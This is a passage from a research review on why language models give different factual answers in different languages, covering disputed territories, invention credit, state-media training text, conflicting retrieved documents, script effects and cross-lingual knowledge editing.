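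*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) gives a firmer figure for contradictions within one edition. It reports that 23 of 700 randomly chosen facts in English Wikipedia (3.3%) contradicted something else in it. This is a minimum, because the search software can miss contradictions. A comparison between editions would need to find a higher rate to show that language matters. People would also need to check the results. *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (2025), which compared German and English Wikipedia, warns that software can report a false discrepancy when it retrieves a passage that doesn't quite fit the question.

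Conflicting sources can't explain every difference between languages. Hebrew Wikipedia, for example, has no article on the organization Kreeda Bharti that could contradict the Hindi one. The explanation is more plausible for facts that many languages cover in different ways. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) compared four models' answers across languages. The average Jensen-Shannon distance between languages was 0.13 for capitals, but about 0.40 for people's occupations and cities of origin. Even for these facts, the sources need not contradict each other, because one language's texts may correctly call someone a poet and another's a diplomat.

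### Contested questions answered from memory

Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, introduced BorderLines, a set of 726 multiple-choice questions about 251 disputed territories. They asked about each territory in English and in the languages of the countries that claim it, 49 languages in all. For 161 territories, Wikipedia names one country as being in control. The researchers compared how often a model chose that country in its own language (C) and in the other claimants' languages (N):

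bias = (C − N) ÷ N

GPT-4's answer was the controlling country 76.9% of the time in that country's language and 63.2% of the time in the other languages, a relative bias of about 22%. Its answer for Crimea was Russia when the question was in Russian and Ukraine when the question was in Ukrainian, with the dispute mentioned in both responses. But its answer for the Golan Heights was the same in Hebrew and Arabic.

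These differences may not come from the sources. GPT-4 could have learned both claims in both languages and give the one that the language of the question suggests the user wants to hear. It certainly adapts to such cues. The bias rose to 34% when the researchers told it to answer as a citizen of the country whose language it was using, and fell to 10% when they told it to answer as a UN peacekeeper. When they asked it to consider the local population's religion and language first, its answers on Crimea switched to Ukraine in Russian and to Russia in Ukrainian, which sources in those languages can hardly explain.

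A larger and more recent test concerns inventions and discoveries for which several countries claim the credit. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, put 21 such disputes to 11 models in 12 languages and collected about 76,000 answers. They counted how often an answer named each claimant:

| Claimant | In the claimant's associated language (%) | In other languages (%) |
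|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov (radio, Russian) | 85 | 48 |
| Bi Sheng (printing, Chinese) | 98 | 79 |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont (aeroplane, Portuguese) | 81 | 66 |
| Choe Yun-ui (printing, Korean) | 71 | 59 |
| Wright brothers (aeroplane, English) | 99 | 98 |

An answer could mention Popov without crediting him with inventing radio. Only 0.8% of answers about radio, and 4.6% of all answers, presented a single inventor as settled fact. Language therefore mostly affected which rivals the models mentioned. Single-inventor answers were concentrated in disputes with a dominant English-speaking claimant, such as insulin, where 23.6% of answers gave only one name.

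Guey and colleagues adjusted for the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in the language of the question, to test whether the amount of text explained the pattern. Before the adjustment, the odds of naming a claimant were 59% higher in the language associated with that person. Afterwards they were still 50% higher. The length of one article is a crude measure of all the text about someone in a model's training data, so the result leaves open whether sources have an effect.

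Kazenwadel and Steinert compared a model's answers with news reports. They asked GPT-3.5 about airstrikes in two conflicts, covering 50 strikes per conflict and repeating each question 50 times in each language. In the final version of their study, the death tolls the model gave were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic for Israeli strikes, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish for Turkish strikes. The model was also more likely to deny that a strike had happened, or to describe a different event, when asked in the attacker's language.

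Arabic news reports gave about the same death tolls as an international database of conflicts, while GPT-3.5's figures in both languages were higher than those in the Arabic reports, which suggests that the model wasn't repeating each side's account. Kazenwadel and Steinert think that it confused the strikes with deadlier ones that got more coverage. Similarly, some Turkish answers about strikes on Kurdish targets described 13 Turks whom the PKK, a Kurdish militant group, had killed in a cave. These errors were failures of recall, though the coverage in each language probably influenced which events the model confused.

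### State media in the training text

Governments can affect a model's training data by publishing a great deal of free text. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched a large collection of web text for pages from state media, which they define to include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. These pages made up 17.8% of the text in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, and in both languages well over half of them came from outlets under government control. The share was 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese. Outlets' accounts can differ sharply, as in English articles about Crimea, where a Russian outlet wrote that "the Crimea peninsula rejoined Russia" and a Ukrainian one wrote that "Russia annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula".

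Counting websites misses text that other sites have copied. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched Chinese web text for long passages shared with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found such passages in 1.64% of documents, and in up to 24% of those that mentioned certain leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Those documents make up 0.2% of the whole collection, about the same share that Li and colleagues found for Chinese.

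Waight and colleagues then tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They further pretrained copies of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, each on one of three kinds of Chinese text: news scripted by the state, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or ordinary web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The other two kinds of text had smaller effects. The original model answered in Chinese that China was an autocracy, but after 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China was not. The effect was weaker for questions in other languages.

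The team also found the expected pattern in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions asked in Chinese and English, with the answers translated into one language. They judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, but only about half the time for questions that weren't about China. With another AI model as the judge, the figure for China was 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within the country, models' answers in that language tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

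These models are old, but the researchers report the same results for the newest models available when they published. The results are weaker evidence about facts such as dates and places, because most of the questions ask the models to assess leaders and institutions.

Governments can influence answers through regulation as well as through training text. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* points out that Chinese regulations require developers to restrict politically sensitive content. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* adds that a developer's home region affects its training data, choice of languages and moderation rules, which makes the effects of these factors hard to separate. Waight and colleagues compared two languages within one American model, which removes differences between developers, although a developer could still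 treat the languages differently.

### When the documents in the prompt disagree

A model connected to a search engine may find conflicting sources. Query-language preference is the tendency to follow sources written in the language of the question. Ki and colleagues built WALDO, a benchmark of about 12,000 questions, to measure this tendency. It tests how models read documents supplied in the prompt, not their parametric knowledge.

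The researchers looked for facts that editors had added to French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali Wikipedia articles but that were missing from the English versions. They gave a model both articles in random order and asked about the fact in each of the two languages, keeping everything else the same. In a second version, they used an AI model to insert a conflicting detail, such as a name, number or date, into the English article.

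For each model, they kept only facts from after its training data ended, and only questions it got wrong in both languages without the articles. This left 24% of the questions on average and made it unlikely that a model was answering from memory.

When the fact was missing from the English article, the five larger models found it in the other article about equally well whether the question was in English or the other language. The three smaller models, with about 8 billion parameters each, did worse by 12 to 18 percentage points when the question was in English. When the articles conflicted, all eight models tended to follow the one in the language of the question. On average, they gave the original fact 56 percentage points more often when the question was in the language of the article that contained it.

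The researchers also reversed the roles, putting the original fact in the English article and the false one in the other. The last two columns show how often each model gave the original fact in this reversed test:

| Model | Difference when the fact was missing from English (points) | Conflict, question in the other language (%) | Conflict, question in English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 21.0 | 86.3 |
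| Qwen 3 8B | 12.1 | 28.7 | 81.6 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 18.2 | 24.3 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4o | little or none | 15.6 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | little or none | 25.3 | 77.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | little or none | 22.5 | 72.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | little or none | 27.1 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | little or none | 20.4 | 76.5 |

GPT-5.5 was no better than GPT-4o at ignoring the language of the question, so greater ability doesn't seem to remove the preference. When both articles contained the original fact, the difference between languages nearly disappeared. The models could evidently read both languages, and the problem was how they chose between conflicting accounts.

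Ki and colleagues tried two remedies on the three small models. The first was to switch off attention heads that favour the article in the language of the question. They scored each head as follows:

head score = (S − E for a question in the source language) − (S − E for a question in English)

Here S is the head's estimated contribution to the answer in the source-language article, and E is its contribution to the conflicting answer in the English article. Switching off the eight highest-scoring heads reduced the difference between languages by only 4.8 points on average, compared with 1.3 points for eight random heads.

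The second remedy was LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The researchers trained the models to give the original fact when asked in English. Another version also discouraged the conflicting answer and rewarded the original fact in the source language. It worked better for two of the three models, and it cut the difference from 63.0 to 1.5 points for Llama, from 59.0 to 1.4 for Qwen and from 58.8 to 0.9 for Aya.

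This is a large improvement in consistency, but the models may just have learned to follow the non-English article, because it was always right during training. The difference also shrank when the researchers reversed the roles, but always following the non-English article would have the same effect. Neither remedy teaches a model to tell the user that the sources disagree, which Ki and colleagues say it should do when it can't determine which is right.

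Li and colleagues found a similar conflict between consistency and accuracy when they let four older models search state media before answering BorderLines questions. The models' answers differed more between languages when they searched only the media of the country whose language the question was in than when they searched the media of all the claimants. But their answers about who controls a territory agreed least with Wikipedia when they searched all the claimants' media.

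### What a good answer would be

Sources in one language are sometimes wrong or out of date about a settled fact, such as the height of Everest. A good model would give the correct answer in every language. It shouldn't adopt the most common answer by default, because sources in several languages may have copied the same mistake.

Sovereignty over Crimea and credit for inventing the radio are disputed. A good answer would set out the main claims in the same way in every language and explain what supports them. For Crimea, it would say that Russia controls the territory but that it is internationally recognized as part of Ukraine. BorderLines can't reward such an answer because it makes the model choose one country. Ordinary tests of factual knowledge have the same problem when they rely on Wikidata. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the example of Loaita Cay, an islet that China,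 Vietnam and the Philippines claim but Wikidata lists under Vietnam.

The correct answers to other questions vary by country. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) includes "What is your country's name?", with different correct answers for Korea, China, Japan and the United States. The age at which a child should be vaccinated also varies, because countries have different schedules. The language of a question doesn't reliably show where the user lives, since someone asking in French may live in France, Canada or Senegal. A good response would include the country it applies to or a question about where the user lives.

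### How to show that a source caused an answer

A model's answers in a language may match that language's texts because the model is adapting to the user or following its developer's rules, so a match alone doesn't show that the texts caused the answers. A better test is to change the training text and see whether the answers change. Waight and colleagues did this for political attitudes. For facts, researchers could pretrain a model on invented events, giving each event one date in the Arabic text and another in the English, then train a second model with the dates swapped. If both models answered in each language with the date from that language's text, that would show the text was the cause.

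Removing training text would also test this view. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) filters its Russian-language data because Russian law suppresses opposing views on some topics. Training the same model with and without the pages it filters out would show what those pages contribute.

The experiment with invented dates would also show whether conflicting sources are a separate explanation. A model that combined everything it read into one memory should give one date in both languages, or vary between the two dates in both. Conflicting sources can explain why two versions exist, but not why the model keeps them separate. To repeat each language's version, the model has to connect each date with its language. It might store the two versions separately, as Gaber and colleagues would expect, or it might learn that a text's language helps to predict its content, as Blum and colleagues' tiny models did.

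## Script, shared vocabulary and amount of text as predictors

If a model stores facts separately for each set of tokens, its factual answers should agree more often between languages that share many tokens. If it stores each fact once, shared tokens should matter much less. Researchers have therefore looked at which pairs of languages get the most consistent answers. But languages with the same script tend to be alike in other ways too, including how much training text they have, which makes these effects hard to separate.

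### Correlations in earlier models

Qi and colleagues measured vocabulary overlap on translations of the same text. They divided the number of different tokens that appear in both languages by the number that appear in either. They then compared this overlap, and several other kinds of similarity, with RankC, their measure of how alike a model's rankings of candidate answers are in two languages. Across 53 languages, the correlations with RankC were:

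| | BLOOM | mT5 | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tokens in general text | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Shared tokens in the test questions | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Language family | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Geography | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Grammar | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

In a smaller set of 17 languages, the correlations with shared tokens ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8. Qi and colleagues conclude that facts may spread between languages in a shallow way, through shared pieces of words. In their example, BLOOM answered a question about where David Cameron worked with "London" in Russian and "Moscow" in Ukrainian. The two languages have a vocabulary overlap of 0.76 overall, but only 0.17 for this question. A single error is weak evidence, though, and "Moscow" may have been a common guess.

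The correlations could also come from overlap in the wording of the questions. When two languages spell names alike, the two versions of a question are partly the same text. RankC counts wrong answers as well as right ones, so a model that doesn't know a fact could rank the candidates similarly in both languages just because it received similar tokens.

Ai and colleagues changed only the language of the subject's name in English sentences about mostly well-documented facts. Script mattered more to consistency than language family or geography in two of the three types of model they tested. But they also found that XLM-V, which has a vocabulary of about 900,000 tokens, was slightly more consistent than XLM-R, a similar model with about 250,000. Languages share fewer tokens in a larger vocabulary, which Qi and colleagues had speculated would lower consistency. One possible reason for the result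 is that longer tokens are less ambiguous. The single token "Tokyo", for example, is less ambiguous than a fragment such as "To".

### Local facts in reasoning models

The most direct evidence on script in recent models comes from Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*. They tested five reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer: GPT-OSS-120B, two Qwen3 models, GLM-4.5-Air and Olmo 3.1. The questions came from ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo, so most of the facts were local ones. They fitted a regression to the results:

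score = intercept + a × reading score + b × same script + c × same family + d × same language + terms for the model and the source language

The score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reading score is the model's accuracy on the question-language version of Belebele, a comprehension test in which a passage supplies the answer. Including it helps separate a model's understanding of a language from its ability to recall facts in that language. The source-language terms account for differences in difficulty between languages' questions.

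A shared script raised the chance of a correct answer by 12.1 percentage points on ECLeKTic and 13.3 on MultiLoKo. Once the regression included script, neither a shared language family nor asking in the source language had a significant effect. This suggests that a model should recall a Spanish fact about as easily in Indonesian as in Spanish, apart from differences in how well it reads the two languages.

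This result doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the view that differences in tokens separate facts between languages. On that view, language family should have mattered too, because Spanish shares far more words with Italian than with Indonesian. But all three languages spell most names the same way, and names may be the tokens that matter for local facts. Language family could also still have an effect, even though it wasn't statistically significant.

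The data also limit what the regression can show about shared scripts. MultiLoKo's translations all go into or out of English, so two different languages share a script only if both use the Latin alphabet. In ECLeKTic, no other language shares a script with Hebrew or Hindi, so for those two, a same-script pair is always a same-language pair. The regression therefore can't show whether a Russian fact is easier to recall in Ukrainian than in English.

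The 12 points may also be too high. For three of the models, Bandarkar and colleagues report ECLeKTic accuracy separately for questions in the source script and in other scripts, and the difference is only 6 to 7 points. The regression and these accuracies don't seem to be based on the same set of results, because the regression implies an average score of 45%, while the four models with published accuracies scored between 18% and 28%.

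### Supplying the original name

Bandarkar and colleagues then tested whether the models had trouble recognizing names. They made each model begin its reasoning with a sentence that gave the key name in the source language. In a control, the sentence stopped just before the name.

| Accuracy on ECLeKTic (%) | Different script, control | Different script, with name | Same script, control | Same script, with name |
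|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3 | 20.7 | 24.8 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 26.1 | 28.6 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.6 | 24.7 | 30.1 | 31.2 |

The average gain was 2.1 points across scripts and 0.5 points within a script. The smaller gain within a script is expected, since the question usually has the original spelling already. Most of the gap between scripts remained, whereas restoring names in the question itself had closed most of the cross-lingual gap for Gemini 2.0 models.

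Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that obscure names are harder to translate between scripts, which could have exaggerated the effect of script in their regression. They argue that the test with names avoids this problem because it measures improvement on the same questions. But if a name was mistranslated, supplying the original corrects the question, so part of the 2.1-point improvement may reflect bad translation rather than a failure to transfer knowledge.

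They also fine-tuned two of the models on a few hundred examples of reasoning that considers what the original name might have been. The smaller Qwen3 model's accuracy on ECLeKTic rose from 18.1% to 18.9%. They take this as a sign that the models sometimes store the knowledge but don't retrieve it. The gain is too small to be strong evidence for this, especially as they found that answers in low-resource languages varied considerably from run to run.

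### Changing the vocabulary

Tokenizers often give low-resource languages few tokens of their own, and the effect of this could be mistaken for an effect of script. To test this, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, trained 39 models with 1 billion parameters each, either on a single language or on English paired with German, French, Arabic or Chinese. They built each 64,000-token vocabulary from 419, 20, 5 or 2 languages, and each language generally got more tokens when the vocabulary covered fewer languages.

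With more tokens per language, the models represented matching sentences more similarly in their early and middle layers, and the logit lens showed the right answers to factual questions at earlier layers. But the vocabulary hardly changed how much English text helped the other language. The researchers measured this by comparing how well bilingual and single-language models predicted text after training on the same amount of that language. On average, no vocabulary moved the result by more than half a percentage point.

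With every vocabulary, adding English helped French most, made little difference to German, and made predictions slightly worse in Arabic and Chinese. Von Rad and colleagues conclude that the script barrier is not just a product of the tokenizer. Their experiment suggests that a shortage of Arabic tokens isn't the cause, but it doesn't rule out a lack of shared tokens, because even a large Arabic vocabulary shares almost no tokens with English. It also doesn't separate the effect of script from that of language relatedness, since French and German are related to English and Arabic and Chinese are not.

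In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) varied token overlap while keeping the languages the same. Models with shared tokens did better than models with none on reading comprehension and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and more overlap generally helped more. Overlap brought related meanings closer together inside the models, whether or not the shared tokens meant the same thing in both languages. In Gaber and colleagues' experiments with invented facts, however, sharing tokens helped much less when their meanings didn't match. The tasks may explain the difference, since Kallini and colleagues' tasks supply the text the model needs and don't require it to recall facts.

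### Writing languages in Latin letters

Transliteration converts text to another script without changing the language. The survey *Scripts Through Time* (2026) describes it as a practical way around the script barrier because it increases the overlap between languages. The effect of transliteration depends on when developers apply it.

Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of three sizes on eight languages, either in their usual scripts or entirely in Latin letters. In the smallest model, Latin letters raised the average score for judging whether one sentence follows from another from 69.4 to 72.6, and the score for classifying users' requests from 69.8 to 75.5. The advantage grew with model size. When they pretrained a model on the usual scripts and switched to Latin letters for fine-tuning, the scores fell to 63.5 and 45.3.

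Shared words probably don't explain the whole improvement. Transliteration leaves English text unchanged, yet the English score on the first task rose from 75.9 to 79.0. With all eight languages in one alphabet, the 100,000 tokens aren't split among several scripts, which may help each language. Zhang and colleagues also found that the gains didn't follow the amount of overlap between languages.

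Results for facts are less encouraging. Ai and colleagues found that transliteration didn't make existing models more consistent. Gaber and colleagues pretrained models on Arabic in Latin letters, but this didn't help invented facts transfer either.

Transliterating a question can even worsen performance. *Script Gap* (2025) tested five models on the same health messages in Indian languages, written in their own scripts and in Latin letters. Scores averaged 5.4 points lower in Latin letters. Because the language and content were the same, the difference must come from the spelling. The models may have been trained on less Hindi or Telugu in Latin letters. Separate concepts for each script are probably not the cause, since *RomanLens* (2025) reports that models represent a concept similarly whichever script the input uses.

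### How often the training text states the fact

A model may also answer correctly about a fact in one language and not another because the fact appeared more often in its training text in the first. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* examines this in OLMo, a mainly English model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers released its training text and copies of the model saved during training. The researchers tested each copy on 1,197 mostly well-documented facts in 12 languages, and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer.

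OLMo reached about 80% accuracy in English after 50,000 training steps and improved little over the next 350,000. In Arabic, Japanese and Korean, it stopped improving much earlier, typically before step 2,000, but it continued to improve in languages that use the Latin script. Accuracy levelled off early in Greek, which is related to English, while it kept rising in Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses the Latin alphabet. The researchers therefore think that script matters more than language family.

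By the end, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance of recalling it was 0.93. This pools all the languages and describes average recall at each frequency, so it is weak evidence about individual facts. The researchers also used each fact's frequency alone to predict whether OLMo would recall it, choosing the best cut-off for each language. In Arabic, these predictions were right 83% of the time, but always predicting failure would have been right 82% of the time, because OLMo knew only 210 of the 1,197 facts. The Arabic cut-off, 3,485 documents, correctly identified only one of the 210.

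The researchers attribute the other 209 largely to transfer from English. That number is an upper limit, since a fact could appear in hundreds of Arabic documents and still fall below the cut-off. Across languages, many of these facts also concern continents and religions, which are easy to guess because there are few possible answers. The model's internal representations are better evidence of transfer. In nearly every language, the rare facts that OLMo recalled correctly had representations closer to the English ones than did the rare facts it got wrong.

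Removing text from the training data separates the two causes more cleanly. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* removed text about certain people and things from the Persian training data, then tested the model on questions that each offered five similar answers. The score for transfer from English was 39.9%, compared with 59.7% when that text was left in. A model with no Persian training scored 27.5%, so English knowledge added about 12 points. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text barely changed accuracy in Persian, so the loss came from the missing information rather than from having less Persian text.

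The amount of English text also mattered. Facts about subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in English transferred at a rate close to chance, while the score for subjects with 100,000 to 10 million appearances was 46–51%. This may help explain why invented facts transferred so poorly and real ones did better, because Gaber and colleagues never showed a model an invented fact more than 1,000 times in one language. But even for subjects with 1 to 10 million English appearances, the model scored 51% without the Persian text and 82% with it.

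Differences in the amount of text can also produce a pattern that looks like one-way transfer. Ifergan and colleagues found that when a model knew a fact in a Cyrillic-script language, it had a 40–60% chance of knowing it in a Latin-script one, compared with 10–20% in the other direction. They suggest that knowledge moves more easily from Cyrillic to Latin. The same pattern could appear without any transfer if the model knows more facts in the Latin-script language. For example, if it knows 50 facts in Russian and 200 in French, with 25 in common, the chances are 50% and 12.5%.

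Models' answers also agreed more often between a language written in Cyrillic and one written in Latin script than between two written in Cyrillic. In the editing experiment, however, a changed fact carried over more easily among the languages written in Cyrillic. *Towards Robust Knowledge Representations in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) suggests that answers in distant languages probably agree because the training text states the same facts in both languages.

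### Model size and mixture-of-experts models

Larger models are more accurate, but not necessarily much more consistent across languages. Qi and colleagues found that average RankC rose by only 2 points between the smallest and largest of four BLOOM models, a fivefold increase in size, while accuracy rose by about 5 points. All four were small by current standards, so the effect of script in models such as Qwen3-235B is better evidence that size alone doesn't remove inconsistency on local facts.

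Many large models now use a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many small blocks of weights, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) studies two such models with 128 experts per layer, of which 8 are active at a time. One of them, GLM-4.5-Air, answered 9 of 383 ECLeKTic questions correctly in all 12 languages, 172 in none, and the remaining 202 in only some.

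For questions that the model answered correctly in some languages but not in others, researchers looked for experts that it used more in the languages where it was right. They switched off about 20 of roughly 6,000 experts per question. In over 40% of cases, the model could no longer answer correctly.

This suggests that the languages in which a model succeeds often depend on some of the same experts, which the router doesn't choose in the other languages. A shared store of facts that the model fails to reach in some languages would produce this pattern. But the method looks only for experts shared across the languages in which the model succeeds, so it would miss separate copies of a fact. In more than half of the cases the model still gave the answer, perhaps because it had other copies or because the researchers had not found all the relevant experts.

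### Separating the causes

Latin-script languages are often related, have a lot of training text and discuss many of the same people and places. Translators can also usually leave names unchanged between them. A comparison of trained models can adjust for some of these factors, as the regression with reading scores does, but reading ability is only a rough guide to how many facts the training text contained, and it doesn't measure whether translators got names right.

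Controlled training is the better design. The experiment with two copies of English isolates the effect of tokens. The Persian experiment uses real facts and isolates the effect of training on text about a fact in the language of the question. It can't isolate the effect of script, because it covers only one pair of languages, which use different scripts.

A language written in two scripts, such as Serbian, would allow a more complete test. Researchers could pretrain a model on Serbian text in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, state invented facts in only one script and ask about them in the other. Grammar, language family and meaning would stay the same, and software could convert the names without a translator. The researchers could then vary how often the facts appear, and repeat the training with the names in one script throughout and the other text unchanged. If this restored most of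 the recall, names would be the main obstacle; otherwise, the rest of the vocabulary would matter too.

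## Whether a fact taught in one language is recalled in another

Researchers test transfer in pretrained models by controlling which language a fact appears in when they edit the model's weights, fine-tune it or continue its pretraining. Their estimates range from almost no transfer to nearly half of the facts taught.

### Editing a fact in English

Qi and colleagues used a method called ROME to insert six false facts in English, including that Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft, into the 3-billion-parameter version of BLOOM. ROME treats part of a layer as a lookup table. The name "Steve Jobs" produces an internal representation called a key, and a weight matrix turns the key into a value, which carries information about him. ROME finds a value that would make the model output "Microsoft" as Jobs's employer, then changes the matrix as little as possible so that the English key produces that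 value.

The researchers compared the model's scores for "Microsoft" and "Apple". The table shows Microsoft's share of the two scores combined:

| Language of the question | RankC with English (%) | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Spanish | 52 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Vietnamese | 49 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Hungarian | 26 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Greek | 24 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

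Qi and colleagues conclude that an edit spreads to languages whose answers already agree with English. Differences in spelling can't explain the pattern, because the researchers chose facts whose names use the same tokens in all five languages. But they tested only six facts, and BLOOM's developers didn't include Hungarian or Greek among its training languages. A poor command of these two languages could explain both their low consistency with English and the edit's weak effect in them. The contrast between languages was also less sharp for some facts. For example, after an edit that credited Samsung with Intel's Sandy Bridge processor, Samsung's share in Greek rose from 0.07 to 0.45.

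Other early studies also found that edits carry over poorly or unevenly, among them *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2023) and *Breaking Boundaries* (2024), which discusses Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. A larger test comes from Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*. They prepared 1,010 false facts on subjects such as history and literature, first in Chinese and then in English, and inserted 1,000 of them at once into each of four models. Their score compares the tokens the edited model produces with those of the inserted answer. These are the results for Llama 3 8B with two editing methods:

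| Method and language of the edit | Score in Chinese (%) | Score in English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, Chinese | 63.2 | 19.6 |
| MEMIT, English | 44.4 | 75.5 |
| PMET, Chinese | 41.8 | 19.5 |
| PMET, English | 43.2 | 19.6 |

MEMIT's edits probably worked in the language they were made in, English or Chinese, but had almost no effect in the other. After English edits, the model scored 44.4% in Chinese, but an unedited model would probably score about 43% in Chinese and 20% in English, just from tokens that happen to match. These estimates come from PMET, whose scores were nearly the same whichever language the edit was in, so its edits apparently did nothing. Hu and colleagues could also insert different false answers to the same question in Chinese and English, and the model then answered differently in the two languages.

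### Why edits miss

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, edited facts in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B in English and tested the models in four other languages. After editing with AlphaEdit, Llama favoured the new answer over the old one for 97% of one set of false facts in English and 90% in German, but only 54% to 59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. Random choice would favour the new answer about half the time, so the results in those three languages may reflect very little transfer.

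They explain the failures by comparing two changes to the value. Let r₁ be the change that an English edit makes for the English key, and r₂ the change that an edit in the target language would make for its own key. The two languages have different keys, so the English edit delivers only a fraction α of r₁ in the target language. It falls short by

g = r₂ − αr₁

Part of r₂ points in the same direction as r₁ and equals γr₁. The rest, r⊥, is at right angles to r₁. The relative size of the shortfall is then

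|g|² ÷ |r₁|² = (γ − α)² + |r⊥|² ÷ |r₁|²

For German, α averages 0.21, γ averages 0.47 and r⊥ is 0.91 times as large as r₁. The two terms are about 0.07 and 0.83, so most of the shortfall lies in a direction the English edit can't supply. For Hindi, α is only 0.03.

Verma and colleagues then trained Llama to represent matching facts more similarly across languages. In Hindi, this raised α to 0.62, but the success rate of ROME's edits barely changed, from 49.6% to 50.2%. In German, α rose to 0.86, but the success rate fell from 72.6% to 61.2%. The success rate improved in Urdu and Chinese.

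The geometry is a poor predictor of which individual edits fail, since the rank correlations between the shortfall and the loss of effect were only 0.11 to 0.22. It also doesn't prove that each language has its own copy of a fact. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out shared representations, and that the layer they edit may not be the one that stores the fact. Choosing the best layer for each fact reduced r⊥, but still left it at almost 0.8 times r₁.

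### Fine-tuning on new facts

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models on English articles about Harry Potter and, separately, on questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They then tested the models in English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. Accuracy rose in English, which remained the models' best language.

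This gap doesn't measure how much knowledge transferred, because the models already did better in English before the training. Questions about the invented authors should give a cleaner result, but after English fine-tuning the models tended to reply in English even when the question was in another language. Chua and colleagues therefore scored every reply by its overlap with the English answer, so a correct reply in French would have scored badly.

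Missing facts also don't fully explain the low Harry Potter scores. The researchers took general Wikipedia text with no Harry Potter content, translated pieces of it at random into the five languages, and fine-tuned models on the result. These models did better on the Harry Potter quiz than models fine-tuned on the same text in English, even when the questions were in English.

*Multilingual Pretraining and Instruction Tuning Improve Cross-Lingual Knowledge Alignment, But Only Shallowly* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called CLiKA, with 400 invented places on 20 invented continents. The researchers taught models the continent of every place in English and of half the places in one other language, then asked about the remaining half in that language. They also taught the models to translate the names, such as "Tempest Hollow" into the German "Sturmhain".

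The cross-lingual recall score is the share of questions answered correctly in English that the model also answered correctly in the other language, minus 0.05 for guessing. LLaMA2-Chat 13B scored between 0.08 and 0.12 in German, French, Italian and Polish, and at most 0.005 in Russian, Arabic, Hebrew, Japanese and Chinese. Yet when models correctly answered a question about real places and people in another language, they usually also answered it correctly in English. Gao and colleagues concluded that this agreement came from overlapping training text rather than from transfer between languages.

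But CLiKA requires more than transfer. To answer in German, a model has to recognize "Sturmhain", recall the continent and produce the continent's German name. It could fail to translate either name even if the fact transferred. Gao and colleagues tried a smaller test with founding years, which don't need translating. The German score rose to 0.26, but the Chinese score stayed at about 0.01.

Lasik and colleagues measured the translation step separately. Llama 8B translated 89% of CLiKA's names correctly into French but none into Chinese, so its low Chinese score is weak evidence about transfer. They also found errors in CLiKA's own translations, where some invented places had the names of real ones and different English names sometimes had the same translation.

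### Invented people with Polish names

CLKT_X, the benchmark by Lasik and colleagues, avoids the translation step. Its invented half describes 400 made-up people with Polish names, each with a year of birth, a year of death and a home in one of 20 Polish cities. The names keep their Polish spelling in other languages. The researchers fine-tuned models on English questions and answers about all 400 people, and on questions and answers in the target language about half of those people. Once a model answered 90% of a set of check questions correctly, they asked it in the target language about the people it had seen only in English.

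| Target language | Range across four models (%) | Llama 8B, years (%) | Llama 8B, cities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 26.6–46.8 | 37.1 | 66.1 |
| Italian | 27.9–46.1 | 40.3 | 57.7 |
| Polish | 22.9–37.1 | 18.3 | 47.2 |
| Chinese | 16.2–26.6 | 18.4 | 42.9 |
| Japanese | 7.8–23.2 | 8.8 | 27.3 |

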